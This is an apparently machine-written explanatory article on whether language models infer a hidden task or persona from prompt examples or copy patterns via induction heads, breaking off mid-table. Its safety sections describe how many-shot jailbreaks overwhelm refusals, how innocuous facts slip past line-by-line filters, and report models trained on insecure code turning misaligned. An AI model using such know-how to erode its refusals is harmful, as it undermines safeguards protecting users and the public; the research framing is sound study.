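# Do language models infer a hidden task from examples in the prompt, or copy the pattern?

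## Two explanations of how a model uses examples in its prompt

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. For example, a model given a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, will usually reply in French. Researchers have studied the effect closely since 2020 and still disagree about what produces it. One explanation, latent task inference, is that the model infers which hidden task or character would have produced the examples and then acts on it. The other, pattern copying, is that the model finds earlier text resembling the present text and repeats or adapts what followed it. The two explanations often predict the same answer, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted.

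### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* writes this probability as P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, … wₙ₋₁). To produce a reply, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare this to having a film script of a person talking to an AI assistant, with the assistant's lines torn off, and filling them in by predicting one word at a time.

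The model's attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head scores the earlier tokens for relevance to the current one and takes information mostly from the highest-scoring ones.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a speech by Barack Obama, a model needs some picture of Obama, and to continue a story about two rivals for a job, it needs some picture of what each rival wants. They use "persona" to mean a consistent character of this kind, with traits and values, whose likely words the model produces.

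Post-training is the further training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers have the model imitate good replies (supervised fine-tuning), raise the probability of replies that people prefer (preference optimisation), or reward it for replies that score well (reinforcement learning). All three methods change the model's weights. Developers also aim to teach the assistant to refuse requests when answering could do harm, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon.

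A language model can act as a rough assistant without post-training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model had not been trained specifically to be an assistant, so the fourteen conversations had to make it act like one.

Each of those conversations is a demonstration, or shot, which is a worked example in the prompt, usually a question with its answer. The vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt holds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. Later models accept far longer prompts, and a many-shot prompt now holds dozens to hundreds of demonstrations.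 In a footnote, Brown and colleagues say that their use of "learning" leaves open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

### The capital-city prompt and the film-review prompt

Take the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:". The right continuation is "Nairobi", a word that appears nowhere in it.

In latent task inference, the model infers a hidden task from the finished pairs, "name the capital", and applies it to Kenya using what it learned in pretraining. The pairs also fit "name the largest city", since Paris and Tokyo are the largest cities in their countries. If the prompt ended in "Australia:", the answer would be Canberra under the first task and Sydney under the second. The model's prior, the weight it gives each task before it sees any demonstration, decides such cases.

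Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) first stated this account formally in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They use a similar example, in which "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" are followed by "Marie Curie was". The correct next word is "Polish", which is again absent from the prompt. They also suggest why a model trained only to predict text would learn to do this. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that recognises a biography early will predict the rest of it better. Pretraining therefore rewards good guesses about what kind of document the text is. A list of examples differs from a real biography, which would not jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name, but the same guessing can still work on it. Xie and colleagues treat the guess as Bayesian updating,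 in which each example shifts the weight the model gives to the candidate tasks.

A model can infer a hidden persona from its prompt as well as a hidden task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) explicitly replaces the task with a persona and treats the first-person statements in the prompt as samples from that persona.

In the pattern-copying explanation, the model matches "Kenya:" to the earlier "France:" and "Japan:", which were followed by "Paris" and "Tokyo". Literal copying could produce only one of those two words, not "Nairobi". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which attributes copying to attention heads it calls induction heads, therefore also proposes a looser version. In this "fuzzy" matching, the earlier text only has to resemble the current text, and the continuation only has to resemble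 what came next. Because Kenya is like Japan, the model would predict a word like "Tokyo", such as "Nairobi".

But Osaka and Mombasa also resemble Tokyo, so something has to narrow the choice to Nairobi, probably stored knowledge of which city is the capital of which country. Once copying relies on that knowledge, it starts to look like inference. The more broadly resemblance is defined, the fewer prompts there are on which the two explanations differ. One workable way to distinguish them is by what the answer depends on. A model that infers a task draws one conclusion from all the examples and applies it to every later question, whereas a model that copies bases each answer on particular earlier passages, which vary with the question.

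A prompt of film reviews might read "A joy from start to finish: positive. Two hours of my life wasted: negative. Warm, funny and beautifully acted:". The right label for the last review already appears in the prompt. A model could infer that the task is to judge sentiment, or it could match the last review to the first and copy its label. A correct answer doesn't show which it did. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of ordinary tests of in-context learning in general. Accuracy on these tests shows that the examples were useful, but not how the model used them.

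Yang and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that the model does something like a step of training while it processes the prompt. This proposal is about how the model computes an answer from the examples, and it could be true whether the model identifies a task or reuses a passage.

### Where the predictions differ

To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter needs prompts for which they predict different answers. Four changes to an ordinary prompt make the predictions differ, some more clearly than others.

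| Change | Latent task inference predicts | Pattern copying predicts |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The labels are wrong | Random errors do little harm if the rest of the prompt still points to a familiar task | The errors carry over into the answers |
| (b) The wanted answer is absent from the prompt | A correct answer, if the model can identify and perform the task | A wrong answer lifted from the prompt, unless the matching is loose |
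| (c) The examples come in a different order | No change, if the order carries no information | A change is possible, for instance towards the most recent match |
| (d) The question concerns something the examples never touch | A changed answer, if the examples point to a broad task or persona | Little change beyond format and style |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) lists four things that an example in a prompt conveys: the pairing of input and label, the set of possible labels, the kind of text, and the format. Random labels destroy only the pairing. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explains that a model inferring a hidden task could still tell that the task is sentiment, because film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are plenty of evidence. A model that copies the label of the most similar review would give a random answer, because that label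 is random.

Systematic errors in the labels are harder to interpret, because copying and inference can produce the same answer. Suppose every good review in the prompt is labelled "negative". A model that copies the pattern will label a new good review "negative". So will a model that infers the task, provided that "give the opposite label" is among the tasks it considers and the examples outweigh its prior for the ordinary one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses flipped labels to distinguish what it calls parrots from intelligence. Its parrot answers "positive", because it follows associations memorised in pretraining and ignores the prompt. The test therefore shows whether a model uses the examples, but not whether it copies the pattern or infers a task.

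The capital-city prompt rules out literal copying, but a model may have seen lists of capitals thousands of times. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using invented words. Their example prompt defines four endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three combinations. One small gib is "gib-il-um", many small vok are "vok-il-nak", and one big zud is "zud-or-um". The model must then give the word for many big wug. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example, the big zud, gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings are new in every prompt, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. This also poses some difficulty for the simplest form of latent task inference, in which the model only picks out a task it already knows, because the model may be familiar with adding endings to words but not with these endings.

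Wen and colleagues use arithmetic instead. Their prompt gives 8 − 7 = 1, then 1 + 1 = 2, then 192 − 189 = 3, and asks for 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction answers 8, and one that continues the sequence of answers says 4. They class the 4 as pattern-matching, though "the answers count upwards" is also a hidden rule that fits all three examples. An answer of 4 shows which rule the model followed, but the model may still have inferred that rule from the examples.

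Shuffling those sums removes the run of 1, 2, 3 but leaves the arithmetic true. For many tasks, the order of the examples carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, where the order of the records has no bearing on whether the drug works. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. An ideal reasoner multiplies the probabilities of the records under each hypothesis, and the product is the same in any order. A model whose predictions change when the records are reordered is therefore not an ideal reasoner.

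A model whose predictions depend on the order of the examples might still approximate Bayesian inference reasonably well. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Awada, 2025) argues that sensitivity to order should be measured by how much prediction error it adds, not treated as a yes-or-no refutation. Copying can also produce order effects, but it doesn't have to. An attention head that favours the most recent match will produce them, but one that favours the most similar match, regardless of position, need not.

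Another of Wen and colleagues' prompts consists of questions and answers about an unnamed person who travels under the alias "Wolf" and has a dog called Blondi. The model is then asked for the name of this person's doctor, and nothing earlier in the prompt resembles the answer. A model that has combined the facts into one persona, Adolf Hitler, can answer Theo Morell, while a model that copies can use only the format and the first-person voice. Kim, Berczi and Ududec use the term "persona induction" for cases where biographical facts lead a model to answer as the person they describe, on matters the facts don't cover.

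A model can infer a task without such spread. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, contrast a broad concept, such as a whole historical character, with a narrow patch, such as answering one particular question differently. Inferring the task "name the capital" should not change a model's answers about ethics. Spread beyond the examples is good evidence for inference, but its absence counts against inference only where the examples point to a broad character.

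### Why the question matters for safety

Developers rely on refusal, usually alongside other protections, to keep assistants from helping with harmful requests. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that no single failure is decisive. Demonstrations in a prompt particularly challenge the training safeguards, because the model sees them after training has finished. Olsson and colleagues raised the general concern in 2022 that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context.

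Harmful examples in a prompt could change more of a model's behaviour if the model infers a persona than if it copies the pattern. For example, a prompt might contain a hundred exchanges in which an assistant cheerfully explains how to break into cars. If the model copies, it should become more willing to help with car theft and similar requests, and the rest of its behaviour should stay roughly as post-training left it. If it infers a persona, the effect depends on what sort of character it infers would reply this way, a question Marks and colleagues ask about training examples. The character could be an assistant that answers any request, or one that does not care who gets hurt. The second might also lie to its user or give reckless medical advice, even though none of the examples contained a lie or mentioned medicine.

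The two explanations also have different implications for defences. If models copy, a filter that searches prompts for harmful demonstrations has a good chance of working, because harmful output has to resemble something in the prompt. If models infer a persona, harmful output may not resemble anything in the prompt, so such a filter is less reliable. Kim and colleagues study prompts in which each fact is harmless on its own but the facts together describe a harmful person. A filter that checks one line at a time would miss these prompts.

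## The view that models infer a hidden task or persona

The case that models infer a hidden task rests on the observation that pretraining rewards good guesses about what kind of document a text is. Xie and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically for tasks, and other researchers have since applied it to characters, including the character of an AI assistant.

### Inferring the theme of a document

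In Xie and colleagues' mathematical model, a hidden concept is first drawn at random for each pretraining document. The concept fixes the settings of a hidden Markov model, which produces the text. A hidden Markov model moves at random through unseen states, each depending only on the one before, and emits a token from each. For a short biography, the states might be name, nationality and occupation. The concept "biography" would make moves from name to nationality common.

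A reader of such a document sees only the tokens. To predict the next token as well as possible, the reader has to work out what each concept would produce next, and weight these predictions by how probable each concept is given the text so far:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | concept, text) × P(concept | text), summed over all concepts

If the text is a list of names with nationalities, this formula shifts weight to the concept that best explains the list, which leads to a sensible prediction for the last name. The formula has no term for tasks or demonstrations, so on this view in-context learning is a by-product of ordinary prediction.

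The difficulty is that a prompt isn't a normal document. The jump from one example to the next, as from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name, is unlikely under any concept, and each such jump adds noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still succeeds if the signal inside each example is larger than the noise at its edges. For an example of k tokens, the condition is

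KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

KLⱼ measures the average evidence the j-th token provides for the true concept over a rival one. The two ε terms bound the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter, the token that separates one example from the next. If the condition holds for every rival concept, the model's top answer becomes the best possible answer as the number of examples grows without limit. The left side grows with the length of the examples and the right side does not, so longer examples help, even when only the question gets longer.

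Some of the theorem's assumptions are technical, such as that the delimiter is not much more likely under one concept than another and that no token is impossible under the true concept. Two others matter more for the dispute. The theorem assumes that the language model fits the pretraining text perfectly, so it describes an ideal predictor and may not describe a real network. It also assumes that the concept behind the prompt was among the concepts in pretraining, so it doesn't cover new tasks.

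To see what real networks do, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens drawn from an equal mixture of five hidden Markov models. They trained Transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They then tested both on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In one setting, with 64 examples of ten tokens, a 4-layer Transformer answered 60% of the prompts correctly, a 16-layer Transformer 85%, and an LSTM 96%. The LSTM may have had an advantage because its design resembles a hidden Markov model. But these LSTMs have no attention heads, so they must have learned from the examples without induction heads, the components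 to which Olsson and colleagues attribute copying.

In-context learning depended on the structure of the pretraining text. When all the documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt didn't help. Pretraining on random text that contained every possible token transition didn't produce the ability either. And a 4-layer Transformer trained on five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones. This failure is the best evidence in the paper against copying, because a model that copies from its prompt shouldn't need prior training on the concept. But the setting was very small, and training a network to tell only five concepts apart does little to make it learn anything more general.

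Accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples, tried all 24 orders of each, and found differences in accuracy of 10–40% between orders of the same set. Even a perfect predictor of GINC documents would be somewhat sensitive to order, because each passage in those documents leads into the next, but it is unclear how much of the 10–40% this explains. Any sensitivity beyond that would seem to count against a theory of ideal inference.

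Large models can also do things that the simple version of the theory doesn't cover. In an experiment by Rong, described in Stanford AI Lab's post, GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a mapping it is unlikely to have seen in pretraining. The post suggests that a concept may have several parts, such as one for meaning and one for general operations like swapping labels. A model could then infer a new combination of familiar parts.

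### How the evidence of the examples adds up

The theory also predicts how fast examples should change a model's behaviour. Suppose that only two characters could have produced the replies in a prompt, an unusual persona H and the ordinary assistant A. For demonstrations D₁ to Dₙ, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | D₁…Dₙ) / P(A | D₁…Dₙ) = P(H)/P(A) × P(D₁ | H)/P(D₁ | A) × … × P(Dₙ | H)/P(Dₙ | A)

The left side is the odds on the persona after the demonstrations. The first factor on the right is the odds before them, and each later factor is the number of times likelier a demonstration is under the persona than under the assistant. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

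posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + Σ log [P(Dᵢ | H) / P(Dᵢ | A)]

If the persona starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each demonstration is twice as likely under it than otherwise, each demonstration doubles the odds. Ten demonstrations multiply the odds by 1,024, making them about even, and ten more raise them to about 1,000 to 1.

| Demonstrations | Odds on the persona | Probability of the persona |
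|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 10 | about 1 to 1 | 51% |
| 15 | about 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | about 1,050 to 1 | 99.9% |

Each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply between the fifth and fifteenth demonstrations. Steadily accumulating evidence can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour. Researchers studying Bayesian scaling laws and belief dynamics have fitted curves like this to real models.

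The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on how strongly each one favors the persona. If each were only 1.1 times as likely under the persona as under the assistant, reaching even odds would take 73 demonstrations instead of ten. Lowering the prior a thousandfold, to 1 in a million, adds only ten demonstrations when each doubles the odds. A demonstration that is half as likely under the persona as under the assistant counts against the persona and cancels one that was twice as likely.

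The sum is valid only if the demonstrations are independent once the persona is fixed. A good reasoner would give a hundred paraphrases of the same exchange less weight than a hundred independent exchanges. Xie and colleagues face a version of this problem, because the examples in a prompt are not independent under the pretraining distribution. Their proof uses the delimiters to approximately separate the examples, which adds a constant error for each one.

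### From tasks to characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models sometimes infer from a text a rough, partial representation of its author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then influences what they write. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model needs some idea of what else a person with this odd belief would believe, even though very few people have ever written such a thing.

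Andreas illustrates this view with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements by a single author, without indicating the author's type. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 such articles. After five statements, a simple linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated was consistent with that type. The network could therefore continue an article in line with a consistent author's beliefs, even though it had no consistent beliefs overall.

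This toy example was built to have exactly the structure the theory needs. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network came to predict with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, though the network never saw the star ratings. Holding the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Larger models don't always keep a character consistent. In one of Andreas's samples, a story's narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but a version of GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the mother always made it for them as a child.

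Andreas's argument is about authors in general, but other accounts apply the idea to chatbots. The simulator account, put forward in 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus, holds that the model can simulate many characters but has no character of its own. The role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues (2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor whose part becomes more definite as the conversation goes on. Both accounts treat the assistant as one of many characters the same model could produce.

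Marks and colleagues, who credit these predecessors, use the theory to explain post-training. In their account, pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the assistant, such as helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each exchange in post-training is then evidence about which version is right. Versions that would have given the assistant's reply gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further.

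Post-training sets the prior log-odds, which the prompt then shifts. A model trained on many polite refusals starts each conversation with low odds that the assistant will answer anything, and a prompt full of harmful answers raises those odds again. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks, long prompts of this kind that overcome a model's refusals, as overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with every request.

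Much of the support for this view comes from training experiments. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then also expressed a wish to harm people. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traced this spread to an internal feature that corresponds to a misaligned persona. A 2025 result by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to prompts. They found directions in a model's activations for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and both training data and examples in the prompt could shift the model along them. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training and prompting affect the model in the same kind of way, which must be true for the theory to treat post-training as a change of prior.

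Marks and colleagues do not claim that this is all post-training does. It can also teach new skills, and it may change the model in ways that no persona explains. In one of their tests, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Completing the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model gave heads a probability of around 50% over many versions of the test. The assistant's preferences had apparently influenced the user's text. They offer several explanations, some of them compatible with the persona theory, but the result counts against the simplest version, in which post-training only changes how likely each persona is to speak for the assistant.

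### Whether enough context can bring out any behaviour

If demonstrations add up in this way, a long enough prompt should overcome any prior. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem to this effect. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

in which P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem assumes that P₋ has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that each new sentence of text from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, on the log scale, however long the text already is. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average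 score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The first term repeats the log-odds calculation. When α is about 1 in 1,000 and β is log 2, it equals ten sentences, the point of even odds in the table. The other two terms add about five more sentences if ε is 0.1. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, post-training that makes a behaviour a thousand times rarer increases the required prompt length by just ten sentences.

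Firmer post-training might make each harmful demonstration stronger evidence for a compliant persona. Suppose that a fully compliant persona always answers harmful requests and the ordinary assistant answers half of them. One harmful answer is then twice as likely under the persona. If post-training cuts the assistant's share to one in a hundred, a harmful answer is a hundred times as likely under the persona, and three of them would offset prior odds of one in a million. Wolf and colleagues offer it as an open conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback has this side effect. The arithmetic assumes that the model treats the prompt as a true record of what the assistant said. A model that takes into account that a user can write the demonstrations should give them much less weight.

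How far the theorem applies to real models depends on its assumptions, and it is doubtful whether real models contain components of the kind it describes. The use of Bayes' rule is not in doubt. A language model assigns a probability to every string of text, and if that distribution is a mixture, the weights of its components must change with the prompt according to Bayes' rule.

In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues apply the result to any behaviour that the model has some probability of showing, but their theorem also requires the model to contain a component that shows the behaviour persistently. A model gives at least a tiny probability to every sentence, including every rude one, yet it may not contain a character that stays rude after any prompt. A rude sentence might be more like a slip, with no character behind it for further examples to strengthen. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge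 that there is no natural way to extract the components from a real model, so nobody can check directly whether it contains such a character.

Post-training might also suppress a behaviour in every persona. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it, and the model changed the subject every time. If refusal extends to all the characters a model can produce, giving more weight to one of them won't bring the behaviour back. But the prompt was short and contained no demonstrations, and a long one might have had a different result.

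The assumption about β is also strong, since it requires every further sentence to keep supplying evidence. Suppose that the first demonstration doubles the odds and each later one adds half as much to the log odds as the one before. Any number of demonstrations would then multiply the odds by less than four, so a persona that started at 1 to 1,000 would never reach 4 to 1,000. Wolf and colleagues show that they can relax the assumption to let the evidence shrink as a power law, which is slower than halving. Experiments would be needed to show whether it shrinks slowly enough in real prompts.

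Even where the assumptions hold, the prompt has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can take in. In a conversation, the user may also have to write more, because the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the well-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case, in which the user needs more text as the model writes more. So the claim that a prompt can elicit any behaviour with a positive prior is too broad. The better-supported claim is that making a bad persona rare gives weak protection if the persona is coherent and the prompt can keep supplying new evidence for it.

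### Whether any result could count against the view

The main objection to latent task inference is that it can explain too much. For almost any answer a model gives, someone can name a hidden task that would make it right, such as "count upwards" or "give the opposite label". Even "repeat the label of the most similar example" counts as a task, which makes pattern copying a special case of inference, so the two views no longer conflict. The explanation of Rong's experiment has a similar weakness, because a model that can infer any combination of familiar parts can infer nearly anything.

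The persona version has the same problem. Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see what such strings could reveal about the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues reply that the strings exploit something like a bug, which spoils the model's portrayal of the assistant. They may well be right, but a theory is hard to refute if its failures can be attributed to a poor portrayal. The result on insecure code is also less decisive than it looks. Careless programmers write more insecure code than malicious ones do, so the persona theory could also have explained the models staying friendly.

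Supporters can answer that the theory makes predictions that could turn out wrong, provided they specify before the experiment which personas are candidates and which traits go together in pretraining text. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Someone who uses those names is far more likely to be a nineteenth-century writer than a modern one, so the theory would have had trouble explaining the opposite result. A model that had only picked up a pattern would have used the old names but still said that there were 50 states. The change in this experiment came from training, whereas persona transfer experiments look for the same kind of spread from examples in a prompt.

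Another risky prediction is that the same examples should have less effect when the context gives an innocent reason for them. Marks and colleagues point to training experiments where this happened. The model learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for code with security flaws, and the broad misalignment did not appear. This is what one would expect if writing insecure code on request is not a sign of bad intent. For prompts, the theory implies that a hundred harmful answers presented as dialogue from a crime novel should change the assistant's behavior less than the same hundred presented as its own earlier replies.

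Refusals among the demonstrations offer a similar test. Copying can explain why a refusal to discuss drugs makes a model more likely to refuse the next question about drugs. If the model is inferring a persona, that refusal should also make it more likely to refuse a request about hacking, even when the two passages share little wording. If it doesn't, the persona explanation would be wrong for those prompts, although the model could still be inferring a narrower task, such as "refuse questions about drugs".

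## The view that models match and copy patterns

Supporters of pattern copying can point to the induction head, which is more concrete than a hidden persona. Researchers have found this component in many models and can explain how it works step by step. Supporters think that it and looser versions of it could account for most of what models do with examples, without the model ever working out a hidden task.

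### How an induction head works

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if each word and the full stop in "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" is one token, the head finds the first "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley". An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer.

The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and stores a record of the preceding token.

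| Position | Token | Stored record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none |
| 2 | Dursley | comes after "Mrs" |
| 3 | smiled | comes after "Dursley" |
| 4 | . | comes after "smiled" |
| 5 | Mrs | comes after "." |

The model now has to predict what follows the second "Mrs". The induction head compares the current token with the stored records. The record at position 2 matches, so the head attends there, reads the token "Dursley" and raises its probability. In general, if A B appears in the text and A then appears again, the head predicts B.

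An induction head makes this comparison the same way any attention head does. It computes a list of numbers from the current position, called the query, and another list from each earlier position, called the key. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a match score. In an induction head, the key at position 2 mostly reflects the record "comes after Mrs", so it scores highly against a query made from "Mrs". The previous-token head must produce that record before the induction head can use it, so a standard model needs at least two layers to have an induction head.

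Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it can continue a sequence of random tokens when the sequence appears a second time. Almost no such sequence will have been in the training data, so the head doesn't rely on a memorised list of which words follow which. Copying what followed a word earlier in the text also causes a characteristic kind of error. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book during the stage of training when these heads form. The model became better at completing "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

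### The evidence from 2022 and the tests that followed

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in these models during the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their gap did not grow abruptly.

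The timing could have had another cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers in general, which would help with many things besides copying. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each token's key could include information from the token before it, which lets a single layer do the kind of copying that otherwise takes two. One-layer models then made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than before.

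Olsson and colleagues also removed individual attention heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Most language models also have feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. The researchers considered the result only suggestive for small models with these blocks. They did not run these tests on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so their evidence for those models was mainly correlational, as they acknowledged.

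Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later ran the missing tests on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91% of the time. They then disabled the 1% of its attention heads that scored highest on matching, about ten out of 1,024, by replacing their output with an average. Accuracy fell to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 86%. Blocking only the attention from each token to the tokens that had followed similar ones lowered accuracy nearly as much as disabling the heads completely, which is good evidence that the drop came from losing the matching itself.

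*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) challenged this view by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output summarises the demonstrated task. The two kinds are mostly distinct, but heads that score highly as one tend to score fairly highly as the other. Removing induction heads might therefore reduce accuracy only because some of them also carry a summary of the task. Yin and Steinhardt tested this in 12 models by removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on ten-example prompts about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it considerably.

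Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. In most of the models, removing induction heads did more to shrink the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, while removing function-vector heads did more to lower accuracy on few-shot tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in newer architectures. Long texts repeat many names and phrases, so copying is a large part of predicting their later tokens well, but this is little evidence of how a model learns a task from ten examples.

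The results of Crosbie and Shutova are harder to reconcile with those of Yin and Steinhardt. Crosbie and Shutova didn't spare function-vector heads, so some of the damage they found may have come from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. The tasks also differed, because "Foo" and "Bar" appear throughout the letter prompts, whereas Yin and Steinhardt chose questions whose answers were absent from the prompt, where literal copying would help little. Induction heads could well be essential when the answers appear in the prompt and almost irrelevant when they don't.

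Attention heads are only part of the copying mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models tested. But removing the feed-forward block in the same layer as the best head damaged copying at least as much as removing the head itself.

### Copying as a vote among similar examples

Literal matching can't explain much of few-shot learning, because a new question rarely repeats an earlier one word for word, but a model could also copy from examples that merely resemble the question. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. They found an induction head that put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. For "January bird",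 it attended mostly to "April fish" and skipped "grey bird", which shared a word with it. Crosbie and Shutova used a similar task, labelling pairs such as a fruit with an animal, and left out examples that shared a word with the question. Disabling 3% of heads still cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 99% to 69%.

This kind of matching resembles nearest-neighbour prediction, a standard statistical method that finds the most similar known case and reuses its answer. The method works for numbers too. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) notes that a model asked for the value of an unknown function at x could find the closest x in the prompt and copy its value as a best guess. A head can also spread its attention over many examples, and the result is then a weighted vote, which statisticians call kernel regression:

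prediction for x = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ), summed over all examples i

Here xᵢ is the input of an example, yᵢ is its label, and K measures how similar two inputs are. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that standard attention is a vote of this kind with K = exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k is the key, and d is the number of entries in each. The exponential turns a small difference in match score into a large difference in weight.

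In the earlier film-review prompt, the model has to label "Warm, funny and beautifully acted". Suppose the first review gets a match score of 2 and the second gets 0.

| Review in the prompt | Label | Match score | Weight | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| Two hours of my life wasted | negative | 0 | 1.0 | 12% |

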